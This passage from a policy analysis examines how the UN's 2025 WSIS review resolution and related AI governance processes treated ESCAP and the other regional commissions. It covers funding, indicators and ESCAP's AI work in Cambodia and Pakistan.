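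It is unclear who wanted the cuts. The UN received more than ninety written comments on the zero draft, according to the United Nations' *Informal Virtual Consultations with Member States and Other Stakeholders* (2025). The Group of 77, a negotiating bloc of developing countries that includes many ESCAP members, proposed no changes to paragraph 124 in the mark-up published by the United Nations. The European Union proposed no additions to it. A government worried about costs may have objected, or the co-facilitators may have removed the wording when they cut the draft from 148 paragraphs to 125.

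Governments were keeping the Compact and WSIS processes apart in general, so the regional commissions were not the only bodies to lose a role in the Compact. In the zero draft, CSTD and the Economic and Social Council were also to help oversee it. Governments had removed those tasks by 11 December, and they also dropped the Compact from the Secretary-General's regular report on WSIS.

Governments did add funding language elsewhere in the text. The zero draft made the Internet Governance Forum permanent without mentioning its budget, but by December the same passage included a promise of "appropriate staffing and resources". The paragraph on the regional commissions changed in the opposite direction. They are still to "scale up" their assistance, but the text does not say who will pay. ESCAP already relies on individual governments, including Kazakhstan, New Zealand, the Republic of Korea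 and the Russian Federation, to fund many of its digital projects. It will probably have to ask them for more, and donors tend to choose which subjects and countries their money supports.

The commissions wanted an explicit commitment to regional reviews after 2025, but the new text is vaguer on this than the 2015 text. This does not mean governments refused regional reviews. The UN General Assembly reaffirmed the commissions' mandates for "implementation and follow-up", which can reasonably include reviews, and it did not withdraw the 2015 invitation. ESCAP's own members also still require a review under resolution 72/10.

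Paragraph 53 gave the commissions a modest new task, again without a budget. Governments commended their work on policy and regulation and called on them to share experience and support policy guidance, technical assistance and training. In the equivalent passage of 2015, governments had addressed only CSTD and the action line facilitators, the UN bodies in charge of each action line.

### What happened to the region's own priorities

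ESCAP got more of what it wanted on measurement than on its own role in it. Governments asked the Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development, a group of international organisations, to review the existing indicators and report to CSTD's 2027 session. The action line facilitators are to draw up road maps with possible targets by then. Governments also recognised that national statistics offices need more money and training. These outcomes are close to what Bonapace had requested, although the Compact had already promised better targets and ESCAP was not alone in wanting them. The regional commissions already contribute data to the Partnership, so they may well take part in its review even without a formal role.

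The zero draft committed governments to targets and indicators broken down by gender, but the November revision dropped this useful detail.

The review also kept its link with the Compact through a joint road map, which a UN inter-agency group was to present to CSTD in 2026. The commissions had asked for one, but they can't take much of the credit. CADE notes that the idea built on CSTD recommendations, which the Economic and Social Council had endorsed in July 2025.

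The resolution addresses Samoa's concerns mostly in language from 2015. Governments recognised that developing countries struggle with digital security, repeated their call for training and knowledge-sharing, and again listed small island States among the countries that need particular attention. Onesemo had asked for more focus on these problems, but the resolution has no new programme or fund for cybersecurity on small islands.

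The result was better for small businesses. The commissions had argued that the Elements Paper neglected them, and paragraph 33 of the resolution urges helping them with finance, skills and access to markets. The paragraph contains no measurable target, which the commissions had also wanted.

### What governments asked for directly

Asia-Pacific governments could also comment on the draft without going through ESCAP. Japan supported holding the WSIS Forum every year and another high-level review in 2035. Both were already in the zero draft and are in the resolution. Japan also wanted governments to promise to help data flow freely "with trust", and noted in the margin that trust was important. As with the Compact, Japan did not get its preferred wording into the text. The adopted passage on data for development refers instead to responsible use and sharing.

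The Group of 77 asked for much more, especially on money and technology. It proposed technology transfer on concessional and preferential terms, and an international "Digital Solidarity Fund" financed by voluntary contributions. The zero draft had a sentence on the importance of regional commissions to capacity-building, which the Group tried to turn into a request that the commissions and other regional bodies help identify ways to finance training programmes. Governments kept the usual formula of "mutually agreed terms" for technology transfer, created no fund and dropped the sentence on regional commissions.

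Developing countries got a task force to study the gaps in financing for digital development and recommend improvements. ITU is to set it up with other UN bodies, within existing resources. The task force's report is due at CSTD's 2027 session, together with the review of indicators.

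## What part did ESCAP play in the UN's work on AI governance?

ESCAP played a small part. Its secretariat built AI tools, helped Cambodia and Pakistan draft national AI policies and organised discussions among experts. No ESCAP contribution to the High-level Advisory Body on AI is known. In July 2025 the five regional commissions asked for a role in AI governance, but the General Assembly did not include one in its resolution.

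### The missing mandate

According to a machine-made transcript from Digital Watch, ESCAP's Tiziana Bonapace told the regional commissions' meeting in Geneva on 30 May 2024 that ESCAP had no explicit mandate on AI governance and that no consensus had emerged on the matter. These were the main limits on ESCAP's role. By consensus she probably meant agreement among member governments, since they decide what ESCAP does. She also said that governments were bringing more requests and suggestions about AI to the commissions, and that the commissions should respond by hosting the discussion and letting norms and standards develop at the global level.

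This was a realistic view of what ESCAP could do. Its members include China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, so getting them to agree on rules for AI would be almost as hard as reaching a global agreement.

ESCAP had some backing to work on AI as a technology. In 2018 its technology committee recommended that the Asian and Pacific Centre for Transfer of Technology, an ESCAP institute, continue its existing work and add newer fields such as AI and big data (ESCAP, 2018). Governments had another chance to go further in Astana in September 2024. The draft declaration recalled the General Assembly's two AI resolutions of that year, but this reference did not itself assign anyone a task (ESCAP, 2024).

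### No known input to the Advisory Body

The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* (2024). Members included Nighat Dad of Pakistan, Sharad Sharma of India and Arisa Ema of Japan, but all served in a personal capacity and none represented a region. The UN AI Advisory Body's published timeline shows three in-person meetings, in New York, Geneva and Singapore. The Singapore meeting ended on 29 May 2024, the day before Bonapace spoke in Geneva.

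An annex to the final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, lists 47 consultation events between January and May 2024. Six come under "Asia":

- a meeting of digital officials from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN)
- a visit to China by the office of the UN Envoy on Technology
- a UN University conference in Macau
- an event on Kazakhstan's use of AI for sustainable development
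- a session on AI governance in Seoul
- a technology summit in Singapore

The list does not include ESCAP or any of the other four regional commissions. The experts met ASEAN officials, so they were evidently willing to consult regional organisations. None of the six events was in South Asia or the Pacific islands, and ESCAP could have helped to fill that gap.

The annex does not rule out an ESCAP contribution. ESCAP could have been among the more than 150 organisations that, according to IISD, made written submissions. Its staff could also have attended the Body's specialist sessions on subjects such as agriculture and health, for which the annex does not list attendees, or spoken at CSTD in April 2024, one of the 47 events. There is no known evidence that ESCAP contributed.

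The Body's findings were a good argument for using the regional commissions. It examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them. The UN could in principle have reached every one of those countries through an existing UN body in its region. The Body called regional organisations "crucial", alongside national governments, and expected much of the practical work to happen at those two levels. But it named no regional commission among the 16 UN bodies it suggested could contribute to a global policy dialogue on AI, which ranged from ITU to the World Food Programme. The list ends with "and others", so it does not exclude ESCAP.

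### ESCAP's own discussions of AI

ESCAP held an informal expert consultation on AI under the Asia-Pacific Information Superhighway, most likely in January 2024. The date is uncertain because announcements of a second meeting give it only as "January this year". One announcement, from ESCAP, mentions the Pact for the Future of September 2024, so the second meeting was probably in late 2024. If so, only the first meeting was early enough to inform the Advisory Body. If both meetings took place in 2025, they were both too late to inform it.

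The first meeting was about regulation. Experts from member States, research organisations and companies described recent AI policies, with an emphasis on the leading countries. ESCAP planned to focus the second on the region's own needs, according to its *Policy priorities related to AI in the Asia Pacific region*. Six to eight experts were to talk online with the national contacts for the Superhighway about good policies, training needs and ideas for joint projects.

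None of the stated aims involved sending a view to New York or Geneva. The meetings fit Bonapace's idea of a place for dialogue, and they probably helped officials who were new to the subject. But without agreed conclusions, they gave UN negotiators very little to use.

The same is true of an event that ESCAP organised in Bangkok on 24 June 2025, before UNESCO's global forum on the ethics of AI. The notice for *Enabling an AI-ready Workforce* (2025) describes an exchange between governments, companies, academics and civil society about skills and AI literacy.

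### What ESCAP told CSTD about AI

ESCAP's written replies to CSTD contain more detail. CSTD chooses priority themes each year and asks UN bodies for evidence on them. It asked ESCAP about AI in 2024 and 2025.

In its reply, ESCAP (2024) named poor connectivity, a shortage of people trained in AI and data science, and the carbon footprint of data centres as obstacles for the region's developing countries. It also raised the less familiar problem of weak statistical systems in many countries. AI tools for public policy often depend on official data, and national statistical offices need rules that let them combine data from different ministries without compromising privacy.

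ESCAP presented two of its own tools as successes. SatGPT uses a large language model to make flood maps. A user types in a place and a period, and the model writes the code that extracts the flood data from satellite records. In tests that included floods in India in 2008 and in China in 2020, it produced a map in an average of 6.73 seconds. ESCAP gave no figure for the maps' accuracy, which would matter more to a disaster agency than saving a few seconds. The other tool, the Trade Intelligence and Negotiation Adviser, helps governments with few trade analysts to prepare negotiating positions.

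ESCAP's requests to CSTD were general. It asked the commission to promote joined-up digital policies, connect regional platforms and encourage countries to join UN agreements such as the regional treaty on paperless trade. None of the requests concerned AI governance.

The 2025 reply came closer to that subject. CSTD had asked for national examples, and ESCAP (2025) described draft policies in two countries where it was supplying AI experts and organising meetings or workshops:

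| | Cambodia | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,000 civil servants | 200,000 people a year |
| Research | Spending to rise gradually to 1.5% of GDP | 400 AI-related patents a year |
| Main projects | A Khmer language model, a public data portal and trials in at least three sectors | A national AI fund and a network of research centres |
| Safeguards | An ethics framework, supervised testing in health and finance, and guidelines for auditing high-risk systems | Human oversight in high-risk uses, and rules on data security and privacy |

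The last row describes AI governance by any ordinary definition. ESCAP could work on it without a regional mandate because each government was writing its own rules and had accepted help with them. This may be ESCAP's most direct influence on how the region governs AI, although it is hard to separate from the influence of other organizations. Cambodia was following UNESCO, ASEAN and OECD guidelines, and Pakistan was also working with UNDP, UNESCO and UN Women.

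The reply is weak evidence of results because it mostly described plans. CSTD had asked contributors for successful examples and for failures they had encountered. For Cambodia, ESCAP listed risks the government expected, with lessons marked "anticipated". The risks are plausible. People might distrust AI in public services, the benefits might go mainly to city dwellers with good digital skills, and there might not be enough reliable data in Khmer.

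ESCAP then set out how CSTD could help each country. The six headings are the same for both and in the same order:

1. exchange of knowledge and training
2. policy dialogue
3. finding partners and money
4. data governance
5. digital inclusion
6. methods for monitoring progress

Cambodia and Pakistan had such different plans that they are unlikely to have produced identical lists. The secretariat probably worked from a template, and ESCAP said that some of the points about Cambodia were only implied by Cambodia's strategy. The lists were therefore suggestions from ESCAP staff, not formal requests from the two governments.

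The second heading is the most relevant to global rules. Under it, ESCAP proposed that CSTD give countries a platform and help shape international norms that take account of developing countries' needs. ESCAP did not say what those norms should be. UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (2026) confirms that governments discussed AI and science at CSTD's 2026 session, but it is unclear whether ESCAP's reply affected the discussion.

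### What the commissions asked for in July 2025

By the summer of 2025, the five UN Regional Commissions wanted a role beyond dialogue. In their second joint paper on the WSIS review, they criticized the Elements Paper for not balancing AI's opportunities with its risks. They proposed that governments ask the commissions to help countries set "AI governance modalities specific to their regions".

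Such a request from the General Assembly would have given ESCAP much of the mandate that Bonapace said it lacked. It would also have changed the division of work she had described, in which norms developed globally and the regions discussed them. The paper presents the views of all five commissions, so it is unclear whether ESCAP had changed its mind or had gone along with keener colleagues.

Governments dealt with AI in paragraphs 84 to 87 of resolution 80/173. The commissions got very little of what they had proposed:

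| Commissions' proposal, July 2025 | Paragraphs 84–87, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ethical governance frameworks that balance opportunities and risks | The Assembly notes the approach already agreed in the Compact |
| A role for the commissions in region-specific AI governance | No mention |
| National AI strategies aimed at health, education and production | No mention |
| Statistics on the use of AI by people and businesses | No mention |
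| Partnerships for training and other support, using regional expertise | Partnerships on AI skills, models, data and computing power, with no mention of the commissions |

In paragraph 84 the UN General Assembly only noted what it had said about AI governance in the Compact. This suggests that governments did not want to reopen the subject in the WSIS review. Their reluctance would have made a new regional role hard to obtain, whoever asked for it. They may also have seen no need to mention AI statistics, because another part of the resolution ordered a general review of digital indicators.

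The new commitments are about capacity. Governments encouraged partnerships to give developing countries better access to training, open AI models, data and computing power. They asked a UN working group on AI to list the training and support that UN bodies already provide, identify gaps and help to fill them, partly through a fellowship for government officials. ESCAP's work in Cambodia and Pakistan belongs on that list. The general call for the commissions to expand their assistance can also cover AI.

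### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Paragraph 87 covers the two bodies that governments had agreed in the Compact to create, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue was planned for 2026. By September 2026, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies listed the Panel and the Dialogue first among the AI governance work on its website (*UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, 2026).

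In that paragraph, governments did not give the regional commissions a specific part in either the Panel or the Dialogue. ESCAP could still be a source of information for others in two ways. The Panel is to draw on existing "national, regional and international initiatives and research networks", so its members could use ESCAP's studies. The UN working group was to present its list of training programmes at the first Dialogue, and that list could have included ESCAP's projects.

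Governments in the region can also go directly to the General Assembly. In June 2025 Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, all ESCAP members, submitted a draft resolution on AI and sustainable development in Central Asia, *Role of artificial intelligence in creating new opportunities for sustainable development* (UN General Assembly, 2025). They did not need a position from the whole of Asia and the Pacific to do this.

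### ESCAP's work on AI in 2026

The Commission is not known to have given ESCAP a mandate on AI governance at either of its last two annual sessions. The resolutions reported from 2025 include one on cities and one on water, according to Eco-Business' *Asia-Pacific countries endorse bold steps for greener, resilient cities at UN assembly*. In April 2026, governments adopted a declaration on ageing and social protection and made decisions on the bioeconomy and transport, according to Eco-Business' *Asia-Pacific governments endorse landmark Baku-Bangkok Declaration on advancing societies for all ages*.

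Their main digital decision that month was to set up the Digital Solutions Centre in Almaty. The Government of Kazakhstan counted 21 co-sponsors, including China, Russia, Cambodia, Pakistan, Fiji and Tonga, and linked the centre to its national year of digitalisation and AI. Negotiations took more than five years, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *A New Milestone in Strengthening Almaty as a Regional UN Hub* (2026). A mandate on AI rules would be more contentious and could easily take longer.

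The secretariat has also written about AI governance in particular sectors. In a July 2026 report on AI in trade, it called for governance frameworks as well as skills and infrastructure, according to Inter Press Service's *AI Helping Modernize Trade Across Asia and the Pacific* (2026). East Asia was the best prepared part of the region, and Pacific economies had the most difficulty using AI.

The technology committee finally met in Bangkok from 2 to 4 September 2026, and AI was prominent. On the opening day, the secretariat launched a report about digital networks with built-in AI. In *AI network raises new demands for digital infrastructure* (2026), ESCAP warned that gaps in speed, reliability and computing power could leave countries behind even where people have Internet access. The region scored 50.28 on ESCAP's index of digital transformation, just above the global average of 49.63,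 but its high-income economies scored nearly four times as high as its low-income ones.

The committee also received the Superhighway action plan for 2027–2030. ESCAP had invited governments to nominate an informal drafting group in June 2025. According to ESCAP's summary, the plan includes actions to strengthen cross-border networks, improve public services with emerging technologies, share digital solutions and build secure data systems. Countries facing the greatest barriers are to receive tailored support.

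These actions give ESCAP plenty of room to work on AI until 2030, but the summary does not mention AI governance. The agenda for the session was similar, with ESCAP listing policy dialogue, the new plan, and the sharing of experience on applying emerging technologies. Governments can still ask for more, since the Commission can adopt a mandate by resolution. Its next session is in Shanghai in April 2027.
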